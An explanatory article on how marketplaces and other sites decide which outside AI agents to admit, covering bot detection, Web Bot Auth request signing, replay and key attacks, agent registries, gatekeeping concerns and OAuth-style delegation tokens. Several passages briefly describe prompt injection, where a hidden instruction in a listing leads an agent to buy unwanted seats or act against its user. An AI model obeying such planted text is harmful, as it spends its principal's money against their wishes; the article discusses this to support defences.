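# How online platforms decide which outside AI agents to admit

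## What a platform needs to know about an unknown agent

An AI agent is software that takes a goal in ordinary language and works towards it over several steps, for instance by searching a shop, comparing prices and paying. Online platforms such as marketplaces, social networks and booking sites now receive agents built and run by outsiders. Admission control is the platform's decision about whether such an agent may take part, and with what permissions and limits. Platforms have long made similar decisions about human account holders and about crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines. Agents don't fit either category well, because an agent can act with a customer's full authority and one person can run hundreds at once.

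### Agents and the parties behind them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop that starts with a large language model planning the next step. Surrounding software, the harness, turns the plan into an action, such as a click or a web request, and returns the result to the model, which plans again. Another layer, the scaffold, gives the model its tools and memory. A chatbot that answers one prompt and stops has no such loop, so it isn't an agent under this definition. These parts matter to a platform because an operator can change any of them without changing the rest, and the same model with new instructions can behave like a different agent.

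Up to four parties are involved when an agent uses a platform. The developer trains the AI model, the operator runs the agent, the principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the platform is the site or service it uses. When somebody asks OpenAI's shopping agent for two concert tickets, OpenAI is both developer and operator, and the customer is the principal. When somebody runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a home computer with a model from Anthropic, that person is both operator and principal. Anthropic is the developer and may not know that the ticket site exists. Loosemore (2026) cautions in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, that these terms do not make the software a legal person or settle who pays when something goes wrong.

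### How much traffic comes from agents

The broadest figures come from Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for websites. More than 20% of the web sits behind its network, according to its summer 2026 report *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience*, dated 30 September 2026, reported that automated traffic made up more than half of all traffic to sites on that network, with AI agents as the fastest-growing part. On a narrower measure, which counts only requests for web pages, the news site The Stack reported a bot share of 60.5% in August.

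Most bot traffic does not come from AI agents. According to PPC Land's breakdown of Cloudflare's 2025 data, humans made 43.5% of page requests and bots with no connection to AI made 47.9%. Google's crawler made 4.5%, and all other AI bots, including those that gather training data, made 4.2%. So Weiss and colleagues are counting all non-human traffic when they write that "agent traffic" passed half of the internet in 2026. Bots of all kinds had already made over 56% of page requests in 2025, so the date they passed half also depends on the measure.

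*Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of 2025 data from the bot-detection firm HUMAN Security, reports that agent traffic grew rapidly but remained a tiny percentage of the total. DataDome, another bot-detection firm, measured a further 41.5% rise in the third quarter of 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*. Most of this traffic comes from two companies. Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, reports HUMAN's finding that Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of agent requests in October 2026. Meta's Muse alone sent 59%, while Comet, the browser made by the AI company Perplexity, sent 3.6%.

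About 85% of those October requests went to product and search pages, which suggests that agents were mostly browsing. They are starting to do more than browse. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports DataDome figures showing that AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months.

All three companies sell tools for managing bots, and they can only count the agents they recognise. An agent that passes for an ordinary customer isn't counted, so the 89% may partly reflect how readily the big companies' agents identify themselves. The counts also depend on how an agent is defined. Cloudflare (2026) classes as an "Agent" any automated activity that acts in real time on a person's behalf. This includes simple fetchers that retrieve a page for a chatbot's answer, some of which would fail the Gradient Institute's test of a loop. Since 15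 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked this whole class from pages that carry advertisements on newly added sites.

### A ticket marketplace and its four arrivals

Imagine a marketplace where people buy and resell concert tickets. One morning it receives four kinds of visitor:

- (a) a shopping agent that runs on the cloud servers of a well-known company and signs its requests;
- (b) an assistant that clicks inside a customer's own browser, where the customer has already logged in;
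- (c) a pricing agent that adjusts the asking price of tickets, run by a seller the marketplace has never dealt with;
- (d) 500 new agents, each with a freshly made cryptographic key and no history.

The cloud agent identifies itself. The browser assistant may not, and the marketplace might never notice it because, as Loosemore explains, the site can receive the same cookies, account identity and device signals as it would from the customer in person. Amazon sued Perplexity over an assistant of roughly this kind. The pricing agent may be honest, but the marketplace has no information to judge it by. The 500 newcomers could belong to 500 fans or to one reseller, so even the number of people behind them is uncertain.

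Blocking all four agents would be simple but would turn away paying customers, while admitting them all would let whoever runs the most software get the best seats.

### Signatures and the four kinds of check

Many of the available checks rest on public-key signatures. The signer's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one. To sign a message, the software feeds the message and the private key into a signing algorithm, which returns a short string called the signature. Anyone with the public key can then run a verification algorithm, which accepts the signature only if the matching private key produced it from exactly that message.

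A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed those exact bytes, but not who they are. To learn that, the platform needs a separate reason to connect the key with a name, such as finding the public key on the company's own website. Making a new key pair takes almost no effort or money, so the marketplace learns little from 500 valid signatures made with 500 new keys.

Four terms describe what a platform might be checking, and people often confuse them. Identification is an unverified claim of identity, such as a request that carries the name of a well-known company. Authentication tests that claim, for example by verifying the request's signature against the company's published key. Authorisation determines what the authenticated party may do. An agent needs permission from both its customer and the platform, so if the customer allows a purchase of up to $200 and the marketplace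 limits everyone to four tickets, the purchase must satisfy both limits. Attestation is signed evidence about what software, model or hardware the agent is running. It can use the same mathematics as authentication, but the signed statement is about a program, and it may come from a chip maker that knows nothing about the operator.

The difference between identification and authentication can cause trouble in practice. In *Cloudflare*, a column on the growth of machine traffic, Manic (2026) investigated the busiest "AI crawler" on the author's own website and found that it was a scanner searching for credentials. It had identified itself using a nonprofit organisation's name without being authenticated.

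### Five questions about an agent

What the marketplace would like to know comes down to five questions:

1. Who runs this agent?
2. For whom does it act?
3. What is it running?
4. Is it independent of the other agents present?
5. How will it behave?

They are separate questions, and a good answer to one leaves the next open.

The signed shopping agent's signature tells the marketplace which company runs it, but not which user it is acting for. If one of that company's users keeps reserving seats and letting the reservations lapse, the marketplace must either tolerate the abuse or block all of the company's customers, because every request carries the same signature. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this problem as general to such traffic, since agents act for millions of people and the website's server deals with an intermediary that hides the user.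 *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a partial remedy called a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled code for each account behind a shared agent, which lets a site act against one account without affecting the others. The code does not by itself show who the user is or what the user asked for.

The browser assistant presents the opposite problem. The marketplace knows the account, the payment card and years of purchases, so it has a fair idea whom the clicks are for, but it doesn't know what is making them. It could be the customer, a large company's assistant, or an extension that a stranger published last week. Loosemore advises treating a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, but never as proof that a human performed the action.

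Suppose next that each of the 500 newcomers could prove, by attestation, that it runs an unmodified copy of the same popular model in the same harness. That would answer the third question about as well as anyone could wish. Yet 500 fans who had installed the same app would produce exactly this evidence, and so would one reseller with 500 copies. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, explain the difficulty by separating several things that people call an agent's identity:

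- the model, meaning the trained weights;
- the configured agent, meaning the model with its instructions, tools and credentials;
- the workload, meaning one particular running process;
- the delegated identity, meaning the authority that a principal has granted.

A single configuration can run as thousands of workloads at once. Infrastructure can tell those processes apart, but this doesn't show whether they have different owners. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain influence or evade limits, and no inspection of the software can rule this out.

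A platform can also infer little about an agent's conduct from its independence. Even if the marketplace establishes that the unknown seller is a real business, with one agent on the site and no ties to any other seller, the agent may still offer tickets that the seller does not hold. It may also obey an instruction that somebody has hidden in the text of a rival listing, an attack known as prompt injection, even though the seller intends no harm. Otsuka and colleagues point out that one set of model weights can respond differently to identical inputs. A platform therefore cannot be sure what an agent will do next, even with perfect proof of its identity.

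A record of good behaviour helps answer the fifth question, but only as long as whatever acts under the agent's name stays the same. The operator can rewrite the agent's instructions overnight, or a thief can take its credentials, without any change to the underlying model. For this reason, Otsuka and colleagues define AI identity as a continuing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what it is observed to do. The marketplace therefore needs to ask some of the questions again after it admits the agent.

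Loosemore's list of the evidence that should accompany a request covers the operator, the individual agent, the person who gave the instruction, the permission that person granted and whether the request falls within it, and the means of stopping the agent, reviewing its actions and correcting mistakes. It covers delegation (the grant of limited authority from principal to agent) and redress in more detail than the five questions do, but it doesn't address whether supposedly separate agents belong together. That omission is reasonable in advice to a council or an energy supplier, which mostly deals with one person's case at a time. A ticket marketplace does need this information, because it rations scarce seats among competing buyers.

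### Three tiers of governance

The difficulty of the five questions depends on what already binds the parties. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents can be assumed to share. The last column below applies these tiers to the ticket marketplace.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis of trust | In the ticket marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
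| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | Provenance: the organisation knows where each agent came from | The marketplace's own support agent passes a case to its own refund agent |
| Federated | Several organisations accept a shared framework | Mediation by the framework or by whoever runs it | Approved resellers connect their agents under a contract |
| Open | No central authority; some parties adopt shared standards voluntarily | Verification, or no trust at all | An agent with a fresh key arrives from the public internet |

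Admission is hardly an issue in the singular tier, since the marketplace can look up every agent it has deployed. In the federated tier, most of the vetting happens before any agent connects. The reseller has signed a contract, the marketplace knows whom to bill or sue, and the reseller has something to lose if it is expelled. A marketplace with enforceable terms can itself mediate a federated tier. Admission control then means deciding which unknown agents from the open tier to admit under those terms, and on what evidence.

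That evidence is thinnest in the open tier, because nobody vouches for a counterparty. Reid and colleagues make distrust the default there, with every interaction contained and verified. The usual deterrents, such as dismissal for an employee or a lawsuit for a company, are also weak because agent identities are transient. If the marketplace bans an agent, its operator can return with a new key. A flaw in a popular design does more damage because every copy has it at the same time. Shared identity registries and reputation systems would help, but many organisations have to build and adopt them together, so the marketplace cannot fix much of this alone.

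The number of unknown agents is also growing. Reid and colleagues observe that the technical barrier to running an agent is low, and that consumers who use systems such as OpenClaw need no approval from a risk or compliance department. Nothing requires those agents to disclose that they are agents. Loosemore therefore tells organisations to prepare for two futures, one in which agents arrive with evidence of who runs them and what they are allowed to do, and a messier one in which many agents are practically indistinguishable from people.

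## Recognising agents: bot detection and signed requests

The ticket marketplace has to recognise that a visitor is an agent before it can ask who runs it. Most bot-detection methods assume either that a bot identifies itself honestly or that it behaves differently from a person. Both assumptions are less reliable for AI agents. Since 2025, several large companies have begun to sign some of their agents' requests using a protocol called Web Bot Auth, which gives a site firm evidence only about signed requests.

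### How sites have told bots from people

A browser or bot asks for a page by sending a short text message in HTTP, the web's format for requests. The message starts with a method and a path, such as GET and /events/4127, followed by headers, each a line with a name and a value. One header, User-Agent, names the software that sent the message. Sites have long sorted bots by this header, although the sender can write anything in it. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent built on the Chromium browser may want to present itself as Chromium just so that pages display properly.

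A site can check the name a bot gives against its IP address, the number that shows where on the internet a request came from. Some operators publish the addresses their bots use. A site can also use reverse DNS, looking up the domain name registered for the address and then checking that this name leads back to the same address. Both methods work well for a company that owns its addresses, but the address of a rented cloud machine mainly identifies the cloud provider.

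*A Scanner Named ARWP* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an attempt to identify a bot from its name and IP addresses. In August 2026, a program calling itself arwp-scanner/0.1 made 56 requests to hrbrmstr's site from eight addresses. An automated review of the logs wrongly suggested, based on the name, that it was probing for WordPress. All eight addresses belonged to Microsoft and were on GitHub's published list for the machines that run its users' automated jobs. hrbrmstr found the program's source code by searching for its name, but could not tell from the addresses which GitHub user had started it.

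A site can use a robots.txt file to ask named bots to stay away from certain pages. The file does not detect bots, and each bot's operator chooses whether to comply. Search Engine Journal reports that Google-Agent, which browses on a user's behalf, does not follow these requests. A site that wants to keep it out needs the same access controls it would use against a human visitor.

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the parts of a photograph that contain a bus. Many agents now work from screenshots, so they routinely interpret images. An agent can also leave the puzzle to its user, so a customer of the marketplace can solve the CAPTCHA and then let the browser assistant carry on. The marketplace then knows that a human was present, but not whether the customer or the assistant will make the next click.

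Bot-detection firms also use behavioural scoring, which combines many weak signals, including mouse movements, how quickly the visitor moves between pages, and the browser's fingerprint (its fonts, screen size and other settings). This easily catches a cloud agent that opens forty listings in a second. Scoring doesn't help with the browser assistant, whose signals are the customer's own, so Loosemore advises organisations to limit consequential actions whether or not they can tell that software is acting. Many sites are poorly defended even against simpler bots. DataDome reported in 2026 that the share of popular websites with full bot protection had dropped to 2.4%. That figure measures the defences sites have in place, not how often a good detector mistakes an agent for a person.

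### How Web Bot Auth works

Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare listed the weaknesses of the older identifiers at a July 2025 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. He said that anyone can claim any User-Agent, IP checks require operators to publish their addresses, and reverse DNS has operational problems (IETF, 2025 minutes). A site could instead give each agent a password, but Meunier and Major consider this impractical beyond a few partnerships, because every agent would need an arrangement with every site.

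Web Bot Auth avoids that by using public keys. It is a set of rules for applying HTTP Message Signatures, the IETF's general method for signing parts of a web request (RFC 9421, published in February 2024). *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) traces the protocol to a Cloudflare proposal of May 2025. The version described here is the IETF working group's draft of 1 September 2026, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google.

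The exchange has five steps:

1. The operator makes a key pair and publishes the public key in a file, called a directory, at a fixed path on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software picks the parts to sign, writes them out as a text and signs that text with the private key.
3. It sends the request with three extra headers: Signature, Signature-Input and Signature-Agent.
4. The site reads the operator's web address from Signature-Agent and fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy.
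5. The site rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against the published key.

Suppose the well-known company's shopping agent wants to see the seats for a concert. Its request might look like this, with line breaks added and the codes shortened:

```
GET /events/4127/seats HTTP/1.1
Host: tickets.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://shopper.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
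    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796472000;expires=1796472060;
    keyid="k3Vb...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Q9xT...:
```

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `sig1` | A label that ties the three headers together |
| `Signature-Agent` | The web address where the marketplace can find the agent's public keys |
| The list in parentheses | The signed parts: the method, the site's name, the path and the Signature-Agent address |
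| `created` and `expires` | The signature's lifetime in computer time, here one minute from noon UTC on 5 December 2026 |
| `keyid` | A code computed from the public key, for finding the right key in the directory |
| `tag` | A marker that the signature is for Web Bot Auth and no other purpose |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

The text that the agent signs contains the actual values of the listed parts:

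```
"@method": GET
"@authority": tickets.example
"@path": /events/4127/seats
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://shopper.example"
"@signature-params": (the contents of Signature-Input, after "sig1=")
```

If someone changes the path in transit to point to another concert, the text the marketplace rebuilds will differ from the signed one and the check will fail. Meunier and Major recommend that sites distinguish three outcomes. A request is verified if everything matches, invalid if the signature or its dates fail the check, and unverified if the site couldn't get the information it needed, perhaps because the operator's server was down. An unverified request should go through the site's ordinary bot checks, since a failed fetch isn't evidence of bad intent.

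The agent has to sign the site's name or full address, along with its own Signature-Agent entry. Signing the method and the path is optional. None of the standard parts covers the body of a request, where an order form would normally put the number of tickets. To protect the body, the agent has to add a header called Content-Digest, which contains a code computed from the body, and sign that header too. Meunier and Major left this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A marketplace that takes orders has good reason to require it, and can refuse a request whose signature covers too little and ask for a new one that covers more.

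The marketplace also has to store each key together with the address that published it. If it filed keys by `keyid` alone, an attacker could visit once under their own address to get their key saved. On the next visit, they could put `https://shopper.example` in the Signature-Agent header and sign with the same key. The marketplace would find the key on file, accept the signature and attribute the request to the well-known company. That company would have no way to notice, because nobody would have fetched its directory.

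A request can carry two signatures, which is useful when an agent works through a rented browser on someone else's servers. The agent signs first, and the browser service then signs its own request together with the agent's signature. The platform receiving the request can check both. The second signature shows that the service passed on a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that the agent's operator authorised the service to act on the operator's behalf.

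### Replay, expiry and key rotation

Anyone who copies a signature can send it again, which is called a replay. TLS, the encryption behind https, hides requests from eavesdroppers, but a proxy or a person with access to server logs may still see the headers. If the shopping agent had signed only the marketplace's name and its own Signature-Agent entry, someone who copied the headers could attach them to any request to the marketplace, including one that reserves seats, until the signature expired. The copied headers would not work at a rival ticket site, because the signed text includes the name tickets.example.

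Signing the method and path limits what a thief can do with a copied signature, and an early expiry limits how long the thief can use it. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo, because it doesn't check whether it has seen a signature before. A site could make that check with a nonce, a value that the site accepts only once. The draft leaves nonces optional, and a large site would have to share its record of used values among all its servers. Very short lifetimes can also cause sites to reject legitimate agents. If an agent's clock is 90 seconds slow, a one-minute signature will have expired before it arrives.

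In October 2025, Patton (2025), writing from Cloudflare, told the IETF's HTTP group that the method might not be secure enough for this use, even with these limits. Patton and Jonathan Hoyland proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection. The September draft does not do this. Its signatures are part of the HTTP message, so they can pass through the proxies in front of many large sites. An encrypted connection ends at the first proxy, so a site behind it would struggle to check a signature tied to that connection.

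Operators should also replace their keys from time to time. The marketplace recognises the agent by its web address, so it will still recognise the agent if the operator publishes a new key next to the old one, switches over and then removes the old one. A stolen key is a harder problem because the draft has no way to revoke a key immediately. The operator can only delete the key from its directory, and each site will continue to accept it until the site's saved copy of the directory expires. The sample directory in the draft allows sites to keep a copy for 24 hours, so a thief could use the key for up to a day after it was deleted.

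### What a valid signature proves

Meunier and Major write that a successful check means "a holder of a key that URL publishes signed the covered message". They add that it is no evidence of who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether the request is authorised.

Fetching the directory shows that a particular website was serving a particular key at that moment. The website may belong to a well-known company or to someone who recently registered a similar name. Even if it belongs to the well-known company, that company may not be the one responsible for the agent's actions. For example, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other businesses run agents, signs its browser traffic with its own key. Rijo writes that Amazon plans separate keys for its customers. Until then, a site can trace the signature only to Amazon and needs further evidence to identify the customer,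 or the user behind a shared agent.

Correctly signed requests can come from a ticket tout, or from a reputable agent that has misunderstood its user and is about to buy eight tickets instead of two. The draft treats authorisation and delegation as out of scope.

An operator can also drop one address and start again under another. The draft includes no measure to prevent this, because the protocol is designed for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". A ban on an address therefore hurts only an operator that has something invested in it. The 500 newcomers could sign their requests under 500 different addresses without needing 500 domain names, because the draft lets operators publish keys at ordinary paths on a website and each path counts as a separate address. A site could group addresses by domain, but it would then lump together unrelated customers of the same hosting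 company.

Signatures are most useful for recognising an agent whose operator plans to send it back. If the unknown seller's pricing agent signs from its first visit, the marketplace can keep a record of its conduct under one address and notice if somebody else tries to use it. The marketplace can do this without knowing who the seller is.

A site learns much less from a missing signature. People's browsers don't normally sign requests, so blocking all unsigned traffic would block human customers too. Meunier and Major state that a site learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature, since the sender could be a person, a bot or someone evading detection. The IETF working group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, also excludes techniques for telling non-participating bots from people. The assistant in the customer's browser is therefore still as hard to spot as before.

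### Who signs in late 2026

| Company | Signed traffic | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | In regular use |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore | On by default |
| Google | Google-Agent | Some requests; experimental |
| Meta | Muse and the Meta-WebIndexer crawler | Some requests since about 12 October 2026; unannounced |

Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai as companies that verify signatures. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes on Web Bot Auth.

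Google added its guidance on signed requests in May 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Google's signed requests carry the address https://agent.bot.goog, as *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains. Rijo reports that Google still advises sites to rely on IP addresses and reverse DNS by default, with signatures as a supplement.

Meta affects the totals most because its agent, Muse, makes most of the agent requests that HUMAN Security counts. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed the signatures in his firm's traffic. Segura saw only a "relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta, gave no percentage, and concluded that sites still need browser fingerprinting to catch the rest. Before October, Muse had not identified itself. If Segura's impression is right, more than half of the agent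 traffic in HUMAN's count probably carried no signature.

All these companies are building on an unfinished standard. The working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, about four months after the charter's target for sending a finished specification to the steering group that approves IETF standards. The IETF's page for the draft by Meunier and Major listed its status that month as "I-D Exists", meaning the steering group had not yet taken it up. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Details have already changed, and some deployed agents still send the Signature-Agent header in an older format, which sites may choose to accept.

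### Lists, metadata cards and traffic controls

A verified address means little to a site operator who doesn't recognise it, so Cloudflare keeps lists on its customers' behalf. Its older list, of verified bots, accepts signatures as one way of proving identity. In August 2025 Cloudflare added a category for signed agents, which its *The age of agents* defines by three conditions: an end user generally directs the agent, the platform it runs on signs its requests, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy. To get listed, an operator publishes its keys, registers the address with Cloudflare and waits for a review. If a listed service later breaks the rules, Cloudflare removes it from what it calls the global allowlist.

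A more open arrangement is under discussion. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a kind of Agent Card, a machine-readable file in which an operator describes its agent. A card can include the agent's name, a contact address, the location of its keys, the purpose of its visits, its expected requests per second and the robots.txt rules it obeys. One field separates a "fetcher", which responds to a user, from a "crawler", which scans on its own. A registry would be a list of web addresses for these cards, and anyone could host one, for example in a public GitHub repository.

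Guerreiro and colleagues' June 2026 draft is less advanced than the signing protocol. It still has gaps marked "TODO", including the format for request rates. The marketplace could use a card to find out whom to email when an agent misbehaves, or to notice that an agent is sending ten times the traffic listed on its card. But operators write the cards themselves, nearly every field is optional, and nothing in the card obliges operators to state an agent's purpose truthfully.

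Site owners can also set rules for whole classes of traffic. Cloudflare gave all its customers separate controls for search, agent and training bots (*Your site, your rules*, 2026). A site can allow each class, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with advertisements. But according to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, a crawler that collected pages for both search and training would fall under any rule against training, so a site that refused training risked losing that crawler's search visits as well. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways*, published on 15 September 2026, introduced an "Accountable" designation as part of a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that sites could refuse training and stay discoverable in search.

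These controls give agents a mixed incentive to identify themselves. *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults* notes that Cloudflare's default block on the agent class covers even the fetcher that ChatGPT uses to read pages for its users. Signing its requests makes an agent easy to classify and block, whereas an agent that passes for an ordinary browser may get through. Signing therefore helps an agent only where sites treat recognised agents better than unrecognised ones.

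### The gatekeeper objection

If many sites rely on a few companies' lists, those companies influence which agents can work on the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* makes this complaint about Cloudflare. An operator has to apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic to be listed, and Cloudflare removes entries whose traffic stops. Agent Community accepts that this is quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers, but calls it gatekeeping for the wider web. The volume rule is hardest on newcomers, who may need to be listed before they can get enough traffic to qualify.

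A small operator may also have to apply in several places. Fingerprint, another detection company, keeps its own register and promises not to flag the bots on it as malicious. A rejected applicant may not learn the reason straight away. Cloudflare tells applicants in one version of its instructions to look up the reason in the dashboard, but says in another version that the dashboard doesn't show it and that they should contact support.

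Some IETF participants had wider objections. According to the minutes of a November meeting in Montréal (IETF, 2025), Kevin O'Connor expected the overall effect on the ecosystem to be negative. Eric Rescorla wanted to protect anonymous browsing and suggested asking instead how to protect sites from bots that generate heavy traffic. A site can limit heavy traffic without knowing which bot is which. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, have since proposed a system that would let sites separate wanted from unwanted traffic and enforce rate limits without linking a request to a particular sender. This would suit a news site worried about overload better than the ticket marketplace, which wants to connect today's purchase with last month's unpaid reservations.

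The working group's charter addresses the gatekeeper problem, though in milder terms than an early draft. That *DRAFT Charter* ruled out any new "choke points" around the identity of bots and asked for particular attention to barriers facing new bots. The approved charter commits the group to "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks" and to producing a document on operational practice that will address the effects on the web's openness. The group planned to finish that document by August 2026, but it had no documents of its own before September, according to Rijo.

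The protocol's design is a stronger reply than the charter. An operator needs a website and a key pair but no one's permission. Any site can fetch the key and check the signature itself, without a prior relationship or a central authority. The draft also defines no way for sites to share opinions about an agent, so it creates no official blacklist.

But this leaves every site to decide what to do about an unfamiliar address, and many will hand that decision to a company like Cloudflare. Checking signatures in-house also takes care, because the site has to fetch files from addresses that strangers have chosen, and an attacker could point it to an enormous file or a machine inside its own network. Meunier and Major recommend limits on file size, waiting time and permitted addresses. Rijo writes that in most deployments a proxy in front of the site does the checking. For many sites, that proxy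 belongs to one of the companies that keep the lists. The unknown seller's pricing agent could then publish its key correctly, sign every request and still fail to get in, because the marketplace's provider hasn't listed it.

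## Tying an agent to an accountable person or company

A valid signature links a request to a web address, but a ticket marketplace can't charge a web address for forty seats that an agent reserved and never paid for. Accountability means having a checkable link from an agent's act to a person or company that the platform can warn, charge or exclude.

Each of these consequences requires different information. To send a warning, the marketplace needs a contact address that somebody checks. To recover money, it needs a payment card on file or a legal name it can sue. To exclude someone, it needs an identifier that the person can't easily replace. A phone number might be enough, even without a name.

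*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, uses the term "thin identity" for the connection between an AI's actions and the human behind them. If an agent causes damage, a court can't judge whether anybody was negligent until it knows which AI acted and who sent it. Regulators would need the same connection to license agents in fields such as finance or medicine.

### The operator and the principal

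The link can lead to the operator, which runs the agent, or to the principal, for whom it acts. If a fault makes a well-known company's shopping agent reserve the same seats repeatedly, only the company can fix it, and warning its customers one at a time would achieve little. If one customer uses a working agent to hoard seats, a marketplace wants to stop that customer without blocking the others. A seller who runs a pricing agent on a home computer is both operator and principal, so one link is enough.

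A platform should also know why it wants to tie an agent to a person or company. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) gives several possible reasons: settling liability, serving agents more efficiently, security, and protecting a business that depends on people seeing ads. These reasons call for different information, and some may not require identification at all. For example, a site that only wants to offer agents a faster page needs to know that a visitor is software, but it doesn't need to know whose software it is.

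It is less clear who must pay once the platform has found the right party. Otsuka and colleagues write that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees an international system of company identifiers, maintains in *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), however, that existing law can allocate responsibility, but that there is no practical way yet to show who delegated what authority to whom. Both could be right, since a court can apply ordinary contract law without a special statute for agents. Either way, the marketplace would need evidence of the delegation.

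### IDs for individual agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Chan, Kolt and colleagues, proposes identifiers for AI similar to an aircraft's tail number, which lets an inspector look up that aircraft's maintenance history. Each identifier would be a unique string assigned to one "instance", roughly one user's chat session with one system. It would come with attributes such as the instance's past incidents, test results, or links to other agents the instance has created.

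Existing identifiers are not enough for this. A user account doesn't distinguish between two agents working for the same user, and the access token a site gives to a piece of software doesn't identify an agent on other sites. If a hidden instruction in a listing hijacked one session of the shopping agent, instance IDs would let the marketplace stop that session, allow the customer's other sessions to continue, and tell the company which log to examine. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares instance IDs to the process IDs an operating system uses to monitor and restrict individual programs.

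Chan and colleagues consider three attacks on such an ID. An attacker could alter it in transit, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption addresses alteration, and digital signatures address forgery. To stop an attacker from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, the ID has to be bound to the output of the agent it describes. For this they suggest borrowing methods from C2PA, a standard for attaching signed information about origin to content.

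The platform must also trust whoever wrote the ID. A large company can vouch for sessions on its own servers, but somebody running OpenClaw at home would be vouching for themselves. If an ID lasts for only one session, the marketplace gains little by blocking it, because the user can open another session. To keep someone out, the marketplace needs an ID that includes or leads to a longer-lived identity, such as that of the operator or the user. Chan and colleagues think a user identifier may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. They recommended limited experiments. For example, a payment service might admit agents without IDs but set lower rate limits for them.

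### A delegation, step by step

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) focus on the link between an agent and the person it acts for in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They want a platform to be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for what it is trying to do.

South and colleagues propose extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two protocols that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets an app read a person's calendar, for instance, without learning the password, and OpenID Connect adds a standard way to log in. Their design uses three signed pieces of data, called tokens: one for the user, one for the agent, and a delegation token that connects the two. If a customer instead pasted a card number into the chat and told the agent to spend no more than $200, they argue, the limit would depend on the agent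 behaving reliably, even when it meets a page designed to mislead it. The marketplace also couldn't help enforce the limit, because it wouldn't know about it.

In a simplified version with a single token, a ticket purchase could go like this:

1. The customer logs in on the marketplace's own page, so the agent never sees the password.
2. The page shows what the agent has asked for. The customer allows it to view and buy tickets for one concert, to spend up to $200, and to keep this authority for six hours.
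3. The marketplace's login server writes these terms into a token, signs it and gives it to the agent.
4. The agent sends the token with its order. The marketplace checks the signature and the expiry time, confirms that the agent presenting the token is the one it was made for, and compares the order with the terms.
5. The customer changes plans and cancels the permission on the account page. The marketplace refuses the agent's next order.

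The token itself might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.tickets.example",
  "aud": "https://tickets.example",
  "delegator_sub": "customer_456",
  "agent_provider": "shopper.example",
  "agent_instance_id": "agent_789",
  "agent_capabilities": ["tickets:view", "tickets:buy"],
  "event": 4127,
  "max_total_usd": 200,
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796493600
}
```

Most of the field names come from *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, while the event and the spending limit are additions for this example. The first two fields give the token's issuer and the site it is meant for. `delegator_sub` identifies the customer, `agent_instance_id` identifies the agent, and the last two fields give the token's issue and expiry times. The proposal's own example is an email assistant whose token lasts a day. Its listed permissions let it read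 and draft messages and view a calendar, but not send anything.

The marketplace can't make all the checks from the token alone. If it compared each order only with the token, an agent with a $200 limit could place two orders for $150 each, so it has to keep a running total. It also needs a record of cancelled permissions, because a revoked token still has a valid signature. In this example the marketplace issued the token, so it can check its own records. With a token from an outside issuer, it would have to check with that issuer at every order, or accept that a revoked token may keep working until it expires.

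A token that passes every check still doesn't show that the customer wanted this particular purchase. If a hidden instruction tricks the agent into buying two terrible seats for $190, the agent has stayed within its authority. Otsuka and colleagues call the missing check "semantic intent verification" and list it among the gaps that no current technology closes.

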